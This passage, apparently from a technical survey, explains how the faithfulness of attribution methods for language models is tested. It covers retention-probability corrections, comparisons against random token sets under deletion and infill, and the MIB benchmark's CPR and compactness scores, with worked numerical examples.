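Some researchers use a softer test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and blanks out the others inside the model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that this test favours attributions with high average scores, because they keep more words. On film reviews, the attribution methods Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT kept an average of 8 and 20 words, while random scores kept 80. Random scores therefore preserved the model's prediction better than every established method.

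The paper's correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ s_i^α = π, summed over the m words

Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would keep one of the four sentences on average. Keeping two requires π = 0.5 and therefore α ≈ 0.48, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.33. The tester repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measures the area under the resulting curve.

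The correction equalises the number of words but doesn't remove every effect of scale. Doubling the original scores gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which already average 0.5 and so need no correction. The tester would then keep sentence 1 with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.64, although both attributions give every sentence the same relative importance.

One such curve uses 19 values of π and 15 random draws for each, so it takes 285 model calls to explain a single output token. The attribution methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. When the test removed high-scoring words from the input of a Llama model, random scores had a better average than three of the eight methods.

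The paper also reports results with the model's attention fixed at its original pattern, so that only the content of the words changes. In the removal test on Llama, this moved the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, from first place to seventh of eight, so much of the original result depended on how the model redistributed its attention.

### Random words under two kinds of removal

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare each attribution with 50 random sets of tokens from the same text. They keep only the top 20% of tokens and measure how much of the prediction remains. Like Carton and colleagues, they correct for the model's output on an empty text. The attribution's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so chance would give 50%.

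They remove tokens in two ways. Deletion shortens the text, while retrieval infill replaces the missing tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that reveal the label. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. When deletion leaves only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, so (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction remains. With infill, the score is 0.61 and only 39% remains. Switching from deletion to infill also lowers the win rate from 92% to 68%.

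Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models and four English datasets, using both deletion and infill. Results for the two operations differed by up to 44 percentage points. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, while gradient scores had win rates of 83.7% and 83.4%. Attention therefore did better than gradients with deletion but worse with infill.

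Such large gaps are unusual. On short texts where deletion gave the higher win rate, the median gap was 1.7 points, and for Qwen on e-SNLI, deletion and infill gave almost identical win rates. Switching between them moved the win rate across 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence, in five of 28 comparisons. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate.

Neither deletion nor infill is clearly right. Deleting 80% of a text leaves fragments, while infill can add words that suggest a different answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both and treating any gap between them as uncertainty.

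With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random. Fourteen of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. But several of the 18 had win rates very close to 50%. With 500 texts per dataset, the standard error can reach 2.2 percentage points, so a win rate of 49.4% isn't evidence of a bad attribution. Nine of the 18 had win rates below 45%, which are much less likely to be due to chance.

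Comparing against random sets matters even more for reasoning steps. In one test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the top-ranked steps gave an apparently excellent comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the ranking beat only 19% of random sets, so removing almost any steps would have done similar damage.

These comparisons take many more model calls than a single score. Testing one attribution of one text with both operations takes about 104 calls, including those for the full and empty texts. Each further attribution takes only two more, because it can reuse the random sets.

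### Curves over parts of the model

The same curves can test claims about which internal parts of a model produce an output. The features are then components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, or the connections between components. The tester chooses a different input as the fill-in, such as the same sentence with other names, and replaces a component's activity with its activity on that input instead of deleting the component.

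The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores rankings of components this way. Let L(k) be the logit of the original input's answer minus the logit of the second input's answer, when the top k of n components keep their original activity and the tester replaces the rest. Then

faithfulness(k) = [L(k) − L(0)] / [L(n) − L(0)]

where MIB averages this ratio over the examples. Its main score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, computed with the trapezoid rule from ten cut-offs: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the components. It is an insertion score with uneven steps.

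In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking directly on this kind of task. At each training step, they pick a random k and give each component with score s a weight of σ(s + c), where σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. They choose c so that the weights sum to k. Components with low weights mostly take their activity from the second input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k changes at every step, the method learns one ranking for all values of k, much as Møller and colleagues' explainer does for pixels.

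Their method came first on MIB's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 on a secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Components that reproduced the model's behaviour exactly at every cut-off would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the original answer far more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the ranking leaves out components that work against that answer. This is good evidence that the method finds components that support the answer, but a higher CPR doesn't always mean a closer match to the model.

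Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives very little weight to small sets of components. The trapezoid rule weights each interval by its width, and half of the total width lies between the last two cut-offs. A random ranking can score about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 in that interval. ERASER's cut-offs are also uneven, but it uses a plain average, which emphasises the start of the ranking instead.

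Suppose one ranking reproduces the answer with 1% of the components and another needs 10%, and neither succeeds at smaller cut-offs. Their CPR scores are close, at 0.99 and 0.93, despite the tenfold difference in components. Arora and colleagues therefore propose a second score, compactness, which measures how often the model still prefers the original answer at logarithmically spaced cut-offs. The two rankings score 0.72 and 0.38 on compactness.
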